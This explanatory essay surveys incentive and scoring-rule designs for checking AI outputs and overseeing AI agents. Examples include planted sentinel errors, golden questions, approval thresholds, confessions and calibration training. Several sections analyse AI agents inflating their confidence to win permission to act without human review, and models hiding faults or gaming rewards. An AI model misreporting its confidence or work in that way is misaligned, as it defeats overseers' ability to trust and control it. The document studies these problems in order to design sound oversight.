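1. Let U(x) be the worker's expected utility from the pay when a share x of the answers is correct. Extra effort raises x by m times the improvement in detection. The worker will exceed some minimum effort only if m × U′(x), evaluated at that minimum, is at least a certain constant.
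2. At the minimum effort, the share of wrong answers 1 − x is a fixed fraction of m. The condition therefore becomes U′(x) ≥ C/(1 − x), for some constant C.
3. Adding up these slopes gives U(x) ≥ C ln(1/(1 − x)), which grows without limit as x approaches 1.

Expected pay for a worker who is indifferent to risk must therefore be at least C ln(1/m). As the AI's error rate falls, this bound grows far more slowly than the required payment per correct answer. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% triples the bound but raises the payment per correct answer a hundredfold.

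The second step requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, so a principal who adjusts the rule as the AI improves can avoid the bound. Suppose the AI errs once in a thousand tasks, and the principal pays 977 dollars only if a batch of 1,000 answers contains no mistakes. In the same example, the worker's best effort is again 0.8, and expected pay is 80 cents per answer instead of 800 dollars. With an error rate of 1%, a batch of 100 and a bonus of 97.70 dollars give the same result. This is hard in practice because the principal must find out whether every answer in the batch is correct, and a careful worker who misses one error loses the whole payment.

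### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose raising the error rate artificially. With probability ρ, the principal replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one on a task whose correct answer is already known. They call these sentinel tasks. The worker doesn't know which tasks are sentinels, and earns a bonus b for each one they answer correctly.

The reward for effort now depends on ρ, so it is the same whether the AI naturally errs on one task in twenty or one in a million. In the simple example, the best effort is ρ × b. If one task in ten is a sentinel, a bonus of 8 dollars makes the best effort 0.8, and the expected bonus is 0.1 × 8 × 0.8 = 64 cents per task.

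The principal also pays a base wage for every task and the cost of preparing the sentinels, and work on the sentinels produces no new answers. Yin and colleagues calculate that, for a given ρ, the principal gets the most accurate statistics from a fixed budget by spending equally on bonuses and base wages. With the 8-dollar bonus, the base wage would be 64 cents, for a total of 1.28 dollars per task before preparation costs.

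The scheme fails completely if workers can recognise the sentinels, because they then have no reason to check anything else. The safest sentinels are real mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. Invented errors are easier to produce in large numbers, but they have to resemble natural ones. With numerical answers, a small error may pass as acceptable and a large one may reveal the sentinel. The damage is smaller if workers can only partly tell sentinels from ordinary tasks. In the simple example, a worker who thinks an ordinary task has an 8% chance of being a sentinel, when the true rate is 10%, makes 80% of the intended effort.

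Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on protein structure data and on a Pew survey about approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages after the 2020 election. They measured the cost of estimating a quantity with a given precision. Sentinels, combined with a method for choosing which items to label, saved about 80% of the budget on the survey data and about 70% on the protein data, compared with methods that paid workers enough for an effort of 0.8. This combination still did better when workers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort.

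However, all the workers were simulated, and their effort was set to the level given by the model's formula or a fixed fraction of that level. The savings are therefore estimates of what the scheme would save if people responded to planted errors roughly as the theory predicts, which the simulations did not test.

Yin and colleagues pay the bonus for supplying the correct answer, which takes work. If evaluators only had to judge the AI's answers right or wrong, they could win every bonus without doing that work by calling every answer wrong.

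Using a Brier score on both planted and ordinary items avoids this. If 2% of the AI's own answers are wrong and the principal plants errors in 10% of the items, 11.8% of the answers the evaluator sees are wrong. A full check is then worth 0.104K instead of 0.0196K. The principal must score both kinds of item at the same rate, or weight the scores to make up for the difference. The principal must also convert the reports, because an evaluator who hasn't looked will now honestly report an 88% chance that an answer is right, instead of 98%. If the planted errors look like natural ones, multiplying the reported odds of an error by 0.15 gives the odds for an ordinary item.

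### Golden questions and all-or-nothing bonuses

Golden questions, whose answers the principal knows in advance, are the more common way to reward care. When workers have an AI assistant, golden questions drawn at random from ordinary tasks suffer the same collapse as other accuracy payments. If the assistant is right 98% of the time, a worker who copies it will pass two such questions 96% of the time. Sentinels are golden questions that a worker who copies the assistant will fail.

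In the contract that Liu and colleagues analyse, adding golden questions makes the test for the bonus more accurate, but the annotator's response slows the improvement. If the annotator's diligence were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. But an annotator who faces an accurate test can relax until they are only just above the pass mark, where the result depends on luck again. Liu and colleagues prove that when the contract holds the annotator at the effort the company wants, the best guaranteed rate is only 1/√(n ln n). At that rate, quadrupling n cuts the variance by a little more than half.

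Their theory also implies that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the other questions. To test this, they recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and divided them into two groups of 45. Each annotator chose the safer AI response in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Annotators received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both golden questions right.

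One group had two golden questions that looked like the rest, chosen because a model trained on human preferences gave one response a near-100% chance of being correct. The other group had the same two questions with an added line telling annotators which response to select. The table shows how often annotators chose the correct response on the other seven questions.

| Golden questions | Annotators who got both right | Annotators who missed at least one |
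|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told annotators what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both kinds of question separated more careful annotators from less careful ones. The gap was 11 points with the disguised questions and 7 with the obvious ones, a modest difference for groups of this size. The experiment shows that two well-chosen questions can help identify whose other answers to trust. It doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because every annotator could earn it.

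All-or-nothing payment has some theoretical support when an evaluator must work on many tasks. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies two rules. The first pays the maximum if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise, and the second adds up separate scores and caps the total. The paper proves that the better of the two always achieves at least a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule would.

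Liu and colleagues' bonus rewards effort but, like payment by accuracy rate, does not elicit a probability. A principal who wants probabilities can pay a Brier score for each report and add the bonus if the evaluator's reports are on the correct side of 50% for every golden question. Honest reports then also give the evaluator the best chance of winning the bonus, which would not be true if the bonus required a set Brier score. This works only if the golden questions include correct and incorrect answers in the usual proportions. Otherwise evaluators will lean toward whichever is more common among the golden questions.

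### Paying people to think where the AI is weak

Planted errors encourage the same care on every task, but people's judgement is more useful on some tasks than others. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) studied a bonus that rewards independent work only where the AI is unsure.

They start from a person who can accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task takes effort worth λ. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

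AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ/(γ + β).

If a correct answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and avoiding the effort of solving the task alone is worth 1 penny, a rational person will accept advice from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. A bonus for solving the task alone and getting it right removes this bias if it equals the value of the avoided effort (λ) divided by the person's chance of being right. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the bonus is 1.25 pence.

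In the experiment, 180 people on Prolific had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. Each of the three payment schemes had 60 participants and the same maximum payout.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
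| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it alone | none | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but participants did not always think more as a result. When every image carried a bonus, participants chose to solve the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus and 32% with the targeted bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they did it for the money.

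The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about 7 points on images where people usually beat the AI. Holstein and colleagues report that this gain was statistically significant in tests that weight participants by the precision of their results. But the gain is only a quarter of a standard deviation, which an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 could not distinguish from chance. The targeted bonus also increased mental strain and slowed people down. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The scheme looks more suitable for work in which a mistake does much more harm than a delay.

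A principal who collects probabilities can target effort by setting a higher Brier stake on the outputs where human judgement is likely to help most. Honesty remains the best policy because the stake does not depend on the evaluator's report. Doubtful outputs also need a smaller stake to get checked. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right, a full check is worth 0.24K to the evaluator, where K is the stake, so a stake of about 17 dollars covers 4 dollars of work. At 98%, the stake would have to be 204 dollars. Targeting works only if the AI's stated confidence is accurate. When the AI is confidently wrong, targeting gives evaluators no extra reason to check, and the principal still needs planted errors or a much larger stake.

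## When the report also decides something

A principal who asks how likely an answer is to be correct usually means to act on the reply, perhaps by publishing the answer or by letting an AI system work unsupervised. An evaluator may care about that decision as well as the score. A strictly proper rule ensures that honesty maximizes the expected score, but such an evaluator may still prefer to misreport in order to influence the decision.

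Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who must hold a ceremony in the park or in a private banquet hall. Suppose she rents the hall if the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 40% or more. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets 5 dollars if the mayor rents it. The mayor pays the forecaster using a Brier score with a 100-dollar stake. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports 40% loses one dollar in expected score but gains five from the rental. Reporting 40% is profitable for any forecaster who believes the chance of rain is between about 18% and 40%.

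The mayor can fix this by subtracting the forecaster's benefit from the payment. If she deducts 5 dollars whenever she rents the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback and leaves only the Brier score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty best for a forecaster with a stake in the decision is a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from that decision. The forecaster doesn't have to know about the 40% threshold, because the mayor can promise to deduct the benefit of whichever decision she makes.

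The mayor does have to know the size of the kickback. Suppose she knows only that it is between 4 and 6 dollars, and deducts 4. If it is actually 6, the forecaster still gains 2 dollars when she rents the hall, enough to cover the expected loss from exaggerating by up to 14 percentage points. The harm is limited because the lie changes the decision only when the forecaster's belief is just below 40%, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. Boutilier therefore suggests a score that penalizes errors most heavily around the thresholds where a wrong decision would harm the principal most.

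Experts can also refuse to take part. An expert who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway may prefer staying silent to accepting a payment with a deduction, so the mayor must offer at least what the expert's favourite decision is worth to that expert. The mayor pays least when the expert's interests already match the mayor's.

### When the decision hides the outcome

The mayor learns whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. But often the principal sees only the outcome of the action they took, and then the score itself gives the evaluator a stake in the decision.

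Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). A principal can take one of two actions, say two repairs to a faulty system. The first has a 50% chance of working and the second 25%. An evaluator who knows this reports a probability for each repair. The principal makes the repair with the higher reported probability, and the evaluator receives a logarithmic score for that repair alone. Honest reports lead to the first repair and an expected score of −0.693. If the evaluator instead reports 20% for the first repair and an honest 25% for the second, the principal makes the second and the expected score rises to −0.562. The evaluator has no stake in the system, but it scores better by steering the principal toward the worse repair because that repair's outcome is easier to predict.

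Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike makes honest reporting the evaluator's best policy.

The lie works because once the principal has chosen the second repair, the false 20% for the first is never tested and has no effect on the evaluator's pay. In Chen and co-authors' solution, which *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) summarises, the principal must give every action some chance of being taken and divide each score by that chance. Random audits use the same weighting to keep reports honest. Suppose the principal makes the better-looking repair nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. The expected payment is then the sum of the two scores, whichever repair looks better. The evaluator can expect −1.255 for reporting honestly and −1.479 for understating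 the first repair.

The drawback is that the principal must sometimes deliberately choose the wrong option. In the example this lowers the average success rate from 50% to 47.5%, but if one of the options is to release a dangerous system, no sensible principal will keep a promise to sometimes choose it. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

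In Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2020 scheme, the evaluator instead recommends an action and receives a share of what the principal gains from it, so recommending the best action is in the interests of both the evaluator and the principal. The principal learns what to do and how good it is, but gets no reliable information about the alternatives and must assign a numerical value to every outcome beforehand.

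### An agent that asks for permission

The AI agent that Lovén and Tarkoma describe wants permission to act without human review as well as a good score for its report. Its type is its true chance of success, p. The principal announces an approval rule q, which gives permission to a report of r with probability q(r). The agent then chooses r to maximise

γ × q(r) − β × (Bregman loss from reporting r when the truth is p),

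where γ is what permission is worth to it and β is the weight it puts on accuracy. The principal scores the report whether or not it grants permission, so somebody must also find out how the rejected actions would have turned out.

The principal gains from a success, loses from a failure, and gets something in between by sending the action to a human. If a success is worth 6, a failure −4 and sending the action to a human 0, approval breaks even at a success probability of 0.4. Ideally, the principal would approve every agent above 0.4 and none below. Lovén and Tarkoma's running example has this break-even point and uses the Brier score, with γ = 0.09β.

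A principal might start by approving a report of r with probability r. A tiny exaggeration then barely lowers the agent's expected score, but it raises the chance of approval by the full amount of the exaggeration. The agent exaggerates until going further would lose as much in score as it gains from the higher chance of approval, which under the Brier rule happens 0.045 above the truth. Every agent adds the same 0.045, except those already close to 1, so the principal can subtract it and recover the true probabilities.

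The straight line leads to bad decisions. It approves an agent with a 20% chance of success about a quarter of the time and rejects one with an 80% chance about one time in six. No other straight line screens perfectly either. If any report below 0.4 had some chance of approval, agents whose true chance of success was at or near that number could send it and lose almost nothing, and the principal would approve some of them. A rule that screens perfectly must therefore never approve a report below 0.4. A straight line that is zero over that whole range is zero everywhere, so it approves nobody.

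So the principal's best approval rule is nonlinear, which distorts different agents' reports by different amounts. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Boutilier, and Chen and co-authors, with the general point that a stake in the decision undermines honest reporting. They add that the principal cannot avoid this problem by choosing the approval rule well, because the rule that leads to the best decisions also makes agents misreport.

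### Setting the bar where lying stops paying

The distortion is predictable, so the principal can allow for it. Suppose the principal approves every report at or above a bar. An agent below the bar compares the value of permission, 0.09, with the square of the amount it would have to exaggerate. It will exaggerate by up to 0.3, since 0.3² = 0.09. If the bar is 0.4, every agent with at least a 10% chance of success will clear it.

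Lovén and Tarkoma set the bar at the reserve, their name for the report that an agent exactly at break-even would find barely worth claiming. Here the reserve is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

| True chance of success | Cost of claiming 0.7 | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.35 | Human review |
| 0.39 | 0.0961 | 0.39 | Human review |
| 0.41 | 0.0841 | 0.70 | Approved |
| 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.70 | Approved |
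| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.70 | Approved |
| 0.80 | No need | 0.80 | Approved |

An agent whose true probability is 0.5 loses 0.04 by inflating its report but gains 0.09 from getting permission, so it inflates. An agent at 0.35 would lose 0.1225, so it tells the truth. Permission goes to all agents above 0.4 and no others, just as it would if the principal knew their true probabilities. If all probabilities are equally common, the principal gains an average of 1.80 per request with the bar at 0.7, compared with 1.35 with the bar at 0.4 and 1.37 with the straight line.

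To set the bar, the principal needs only the break-even point, the scoring rule and the ratio γ/β. The bar does not depend on how common each type is, unlike the reserve price in Myerson's theory of auctions, which depends on the distribution of the bidders' values.

The method works for every strictly proper score, but the formula "break-even plus the square root of γ/β" holds only for the Brier score. For example, Lovén and Tarkoma describe a score built on the curve p² + p³/2, for which the reserve is 0.622. A principal who used 0.7 anyway would turn away agents with types between 0.40 and about 0.48, and would lose 2% of the possible gain if all types were equally common.

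Under the Brier rule, if permission is worth enough to agents, no approval threshold keeps out all those below break-even. An agent at the break-even point of 0.4 loses only 0.36 on average by claiming 100%, so once γ exceeds 0.36 of β, some agents below break-even will claim 100% too. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving claims of 100% only some of the time. If γ is 0.72 of β, approving half of them halves the value of the claim, so agents below 0.4 no longer gain by making it. They prove that this is the best of the rules that keep out nearly all such agents, but leave open whether a rule that lets some of them in could do better. In this example, one does. If all types are equally common, approving every claim of 100% lets in agents down to about 0.15 but gains the principal 1.49 per request, compared with 0.90 from approving half. The problem never arises under the logarithmic rule, because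 the loss from claiming certainty has no limit.

### Raising the chance of approval gradually

A bar at exactly 0.7 rejects a report of 0.69 and approves one of 0.70, and few real approval processes work that way. The principal can make the change gradual by setting the chance of approval for a report r to zero up to 0.4, then having it rise as (r − 0.4)²/0.09 until it reaches 1 at 0.7. A report of 0.5 then has an 11% chance of approval, and one of 0.6 has a 44% chance.

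Lovén and Tarkoma call this curve the ramp. At every point on it, the extra chance of approval is worth exactly what an agent at 0.4 loses by exaggerating. A worse agent would have to exaggerate more for the same chance, so it reports honestly. A better agent gains from each further step, so it raises its report to 0.7. The ramp leads to the same decisions as the sharp bar.

The approval chance may also follow other paths below the ramp, provided it reaches 1 at 0.7 and climbs fast enough. Just short of 0.7, an agent at 0.4 loses score at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 per unit of further exaggeration. Approval is worth 0.09, so the last step is worth taking only if the chance of approval rises at a rate of at least 0.6/0.09 = 20/3, the critical slope. At that point, one more percentage point in the report must raise the chance of approval by at least 6.7 points. The shallowest rule that still screens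 perfectly keeps the chance at zero up to 0.55, then raises it in a straight line to 1 at 0.7.

With a shallower rule, agents just above break-even stop short of the top and sometimes miss out on approval. The principal loses little, because it cares least about these agents. The loss grows with the cube of the slope's shortfall from the critical value. In the example, with all types equally common, the principal need lose no more than 0.02% of the possible gain if the limit is 10% below the critical slope, and no more than about 1.5% if it is 40% below. A principal with a fairly gentle approval process can probably accept this loss.

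For the same break-even point and reserve, the rule must be 11.6% steeper with the logarithmic score than with the Brier score.

In the abstract of their May 2026 version, Lovén and Tarkoma were more critical of gradual approval. They stated that under every score except Brier's, a smooth rule leaves the principal worse off by at least a fixed positive amount, and they recommended sharp thresholds as the design that preserves calibration. The November 2026 version shows that no such bound exists. A rule with no corner must level off as it reaches 0.7, which makes it too shallow there to screen perfectly, but it can come as close to perfect screening as the principal likes. For instance, rounding the ramp's corner over a width of 0.02 falsely approves some agents in a band about half a percentage point wide below 0.4, and gives every agent above 0.4 at least a 98.6% chance of approval. The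 later version also states that agents inflate their reports under both sharp thresholds and ramps.

### Who else reads the number

The inflation does no harm if the report is used only to decide whether to grant permission. This can be the case for an approval gate for an AI agent, or for admission to a marketplace that discards the applicant's stated score afterwards.

The situation is different when someone else uses the reported number. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a clinician who reads a triage score, forecasts that are averaged, and reports that set an insurance premium or a capital charge. In the example, every agent whose chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. If all types are equally common, these agents' average chance is 0.55, so a reader who takes the 70% at face value is too optimistic by 15 percentage points on average. Unlike under the straight line, no correction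 can recover the individual probabilities, because agents at 0.41 and 0.69 both report 0.7. Someone who looked at many reports would notice the cluster at 0.7 but still couldn't tell those agents apart.

The principal has to know γ and β, which depend on how the agent was trained. If permission is actually worth 0.16 of the accuracy weight and the principal leaves the bar at 0.7, agents down to 0.3 get through. If it is worth only 0.04, agents between 0.4 and 0.5 stay out. Either mistake loses only about 3% of the possible gain when types are equally common. The loss would be far larger if most requests came from the agents wrongly let in or kept out.

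The model also covers only a single request. An overseer who deals with the same agent repeatedly could threaten to withdraw its autonomy for inflated reports, which would reduce the incentive to exaggerate to get permission, but evidence of exaggeration accumulates slowly. The number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting one half as large takes four times as many outcomes.

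Finally, the agent has one number to report and one action in mind. With several numbers, the approval threshold becomes a boundary in the space of possible reports, and under scores other than Brier's the penalty for exaggerating depends on the direction. An agent that can choose its action can also get permission by proposing something safe but less useful and truthfully reporting high confidence in it. Lovén and colleagues examine this strategy and prove that, if some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable ability and the approval threshold is meaningful, the agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without asking.

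The same paper reports a test with language models in 540 configurations. It used Best-of-N selection, in which the experimenter samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. All five hypotheses held up, and did so again on two more model families. This supports the claim that such a reward favours inflated confidence, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would learn to write, because selection doesn't change the model.

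### Reports that change the outcome

A report can also affect whether the predicted event happens. A forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy sooner, pushing prices up. A warning that software will probably fail may lead its developers to fix it.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models the self-fulfilling case by moving the true probability part of the way toward the report. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a report moves that chance a fifth of the way from 70% to the reported probability. A report of 70% leaves the chance unchanged, so it is accurate. But under the Brier rule, the report with the highest expected score is about 77%, which raises the true chance to about 71%. The evaluator loses a little through inaccuracy but gains more because the event has become easier to predict. If the report moves the probability at least half of the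 way, the evaluator does best by reporting 100% for any event it believes is more likely than not.

Chan proves that every strictly proper score has this fault. Unless the probability is 0, ½ or 1, some report close to the accurate one has a higher expected score. The same fault arises with self-defeating forecasts, such as a confident election prediction that keeps the winner's supporters at home, but the evaluator then hedges toward 50%. Fining evaluators for false reports reduces the manipulation but doesn't end it. Chan's alternative is a fixed salary plus a fine that becomes more likely the further the report is from the original probability. But an auditor who could judge that distance would have little need for the evaluator, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

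The principal can instead ask for a separate prediction for each possible response to the report. The response then no longer invalidates the forecast, but the evaluator can influence which response the principal picks, so Othman and Sandholm's problem returns.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. A more predictable action raises everybody's score equally, so nobody gains by steering the principal toward it. In the example of the two repairs, suppose both forecasters understate the first one's chance of success at 20%, which leads the principal to choose the second. Both then receive zero. If the principal believes the more favourable of two conflicting reports, either forecaster could get the first repair chosen by reporting its true chance of 50%, and could expect to beat the other by 0.223. A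 forecaster who instead overstates the second repair's chance at 60% will see the principal choose it, and can expect to lose to an honest rival by 0.253.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the principal takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly about it, and that only zero-sum scoring achieves this. In a toy environment, training models on the zero-sum score made them more accurate and could remove manipulation they had already learned.

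The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but principals often consult several evaluators because each knows different things. Honesty is also no longer a dominant strategy, because a forecaster who knew that a rival was badly wrong about one action could profit by misleading the principal into taking it. Competition cancels only the stake that the score gives forecasters in the decision, so two evaluators who want an AI system released for other reasons can still both vouch for it.

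### Comparing the remedies

The most obvious remedy for an outside stake is to pay more for accuracy. With a single approval threshold this is expensive, because the exaggeration shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the payment. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, reducing it from 30 points to 5 requires multiplying the payment for accuracy by 36.

Raising the payment reduces the distortion faster when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose the principal will release an AI system to 1,000 × r users, where r is the evaluator's reported probability that it is safe, and the evaluator earns one cent per user. With a Brier stake of 50 dollars, the evaluator maximizes expected earnings by reporting a probability 10 percentage points too high, which gives 100 too many users access. With a stake of 500 dollars, the report is one point too high and 10 too many users get access.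 The distortion is proportional to the evaluator's outside stake, so the principal can hold the distortion constant by raising the Brier stake in proportion to the outside stake.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no mechanism with a limited budget can completely remove this distortion. Any decision that depends on the reports has an error at least proportional to the evaluators' total outside stake divided by the budget. This is consistent with the perfect screening in Lovén and Tarkoma's model because the principal there knows the stake exactly, whereas the principal here knows only a limit on its size. Wüthrich and colleagues also design payments that come close to the minimum error for a family of decision rules by concentrating the incentive where the decision is most sensitive to the report.

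Bribes are easier to defeat than the evaluator's own interests. Suppose a company earns 10 cents per user and offers the evaluator a share of it. The company must pay that share on every user, including the 700 or so that an honest report of 70% would have brought anyway. With the 500-dollar stake, offering a tenth of a cent per user costs the company about 70 cents and brings one extra user, worth 10 cents. With the 50-dollar stake, the same offer brings ten extra users, worth a dollar, so the bribe is profitable. A large enough stake can therefore stop a rational briber completely.

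Charging for approval is Boutilier's deduction applied to permission. If the agent in the example forfeits 0.09 of its accuracy weight whenever the principal approves it, it gains nothing on balance from permission. It then reports honestly, and the principal can lower the bar to 0.4. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every mechanism that makes honesty best must include this charge. The charge makes the reported number honest but doesn't improve the decisions, so it is useful only if someone else needs the number. Small errors in the charge also matter. A charge of 0.08 leaves a net gain of 0.01 from approval, which is enough to make agents between 0.3 and 0.4 lie to clear the bar. An AI agent has no money to forfeit, so the charge has to come out of its reward. A developer who controls the reward, and whose training made the agent value permission, could instead stop rewarding permission.

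Randomising solves Othman and Sandholm's problem but does little about an outside stake. Dividing a score by the chance of an action restores the right incentives because the principal sets the score, but the principal cannot rescale what permission is worth to the agent in the same way. Suppose the principal sends three requests in four to a human regardless of the report. That divides the value of a high report by four and halves the exaggeration to 15 points, but three quarters of the good requests no longer get through. Boutilier suggested that a randomised decision rule that shifts gradually with the report might allow honest reporting if the score is curved enough. An ordinary smooth score would not allow it, because even a gentle rise in the chance of approval is worth more to the agent than the score lost through a small enough lie. A score with a sharp corner at the honest report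 could prevent such lies, but bounded payments cannot have a large corner at every belief.

The remaining option is to separate the report from the decision. If the principal simply ignores the report when deciding, they learn the truth but make no use of it. The practical version, which Lovén and colleagues list among their remedies, is to separate the roles. A second evaluator that gains nothing when the agent gets permission can judge the agent's plan under an ordinary proper score, and the principal can act on that report without correcting for inflation. The second evaluator may know less than the agent about the agent's chances. It must also be indifferent to whether the agent gets permission, which is doubtful if it is a copy of the same model.

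A developer can also separate the rewards within one model, as OpenAI has tried with what it calls confessions. After its main answer, the model writes an account of where it fell short of its instructions, and training rewards that account only for honesty. Admitting a fault does not lower the reward for the answer, so that reward gives the model no reason to hide the fault. This protection covers only the rewards that the developer keeps separate. If an overseer later uses confessions to decide whether the model may act alone, a model that values acting alone will again have something to gain by leaving faults out.

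## Using the score as a training reward for AI evaluators

When a developer uses a score as a training reward, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring reports become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning.

### What the theorem means for a trained model

Training an AI evaluator on the score can correct overconfidence as well as dishonesty. A contractor's best report is what they believe. In training, the reward depends on what happened, so training reinforces reports that match the facts, regardless of what the model believed at the start. If 60% of the answers in some recognisable group are correct, the best report for that group is 60%, even for a model that began by reporting 90%.

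The theorem identifies the best reports but does not show that training will reach them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The penalty for each answer was the average squared error across the 101 numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They prove that a model minimises this penalty by always stating the number closest to its true chance of being correct.

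They measured the results by expected calibration error, which sorts the reports into bands, finds the gap in each band between the average report and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, training cut the error from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model. For a Qwen model, the error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, although the training penalty and its optimum were the same.

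The theorem also does not show that the model aims to get reward. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, and the model may have no representation of it. Training with a reliable grader could produce a model that reports honestly out of habit, one that predicts the grader's verdict, or one that tries to maximize reward. All three would give the same reports during training but could behave differently once the grader makes mistakes or stops scoring.

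Training also leaves open what the model does on tasks that nobody scores. If a developer scores only mathematics, a model that reports honestly on everything earns the same reward as one that reports honestly on mathematics but claims 95% confidence on every legal question. Since the reward does not favor the honest model, the developer has to measure whether honesty carries over to unscored tasks.

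### How the training algorithm can change the rule

Suppose a model picks one of several options at random, according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if not. Its average reward is the probability it gave to the right option. This is the straight-line rule, which rewards exaggeration, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained on this reward will be overconfident.

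A small change repairs it. Let pₐ be the probability the model gives to option a, and let cₐ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if not. If the reward for choosing a is cₐ − pₐ, the average update to the weights is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇Σ (cₐ − pₐ)²,

where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. On average, then, training lowers the Brier penalty, even though the program only ever checks the option the model chose.

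Even with a proper scoring rule, other details of the training algorithm can remove the incentive to report honestly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each response's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

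Suppose a model forecasts an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Under the logarithmic rule, raising the report slightly from r gains 1/r per unit if the event happens and loses 1/(1 − r) if it does not. The average gain and loss balance at r = 0.7. But when the reports in a group lie close together, the standard deviation of their rewards is also proportional to 1/r or 1/(1 − r), depending on the outcome, so dividing the rewards by it cancels the difference. Both outcomes then push the report equally hard, as they would under the straight-line rule. Because the event happens seven times in ten, upward pushes outnumber downward ones at every value of r, and the report drifts toward 1.

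*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) observed this effect. With the same logarithmic reward, GRPO produced highly overconfident models, while two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones. The paper traces the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which many later experiments with scoring rules leave out.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the confidence

To stop a model from answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%, *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer to the Brier score. The model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence r. It then receives

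1 − (1 − r)² if the answer is correct, and −r² if it is wrong.

The paper proves that this reward favours both honest confidence and correct answers. Take an answer with a chance p of being correct. The extra 1 does not depend on r, so the best report is still p. With r = p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p².

The average reward rises with p, the chance that the answer is correct, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

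The same argument gives the size of bonus needed under other rules. A bonus of λ for correct answers adds the straight line λp to G, the curve of expected scores. The total rises everywhere only if the slope of G never falls below −λ. For the Brier penalty, the slope is lowest at p = 0, where it is −1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets.

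| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing. On HotpotQA, adding the written analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the model trained with the Brier term raised the error only from 0.03 to 0.09.

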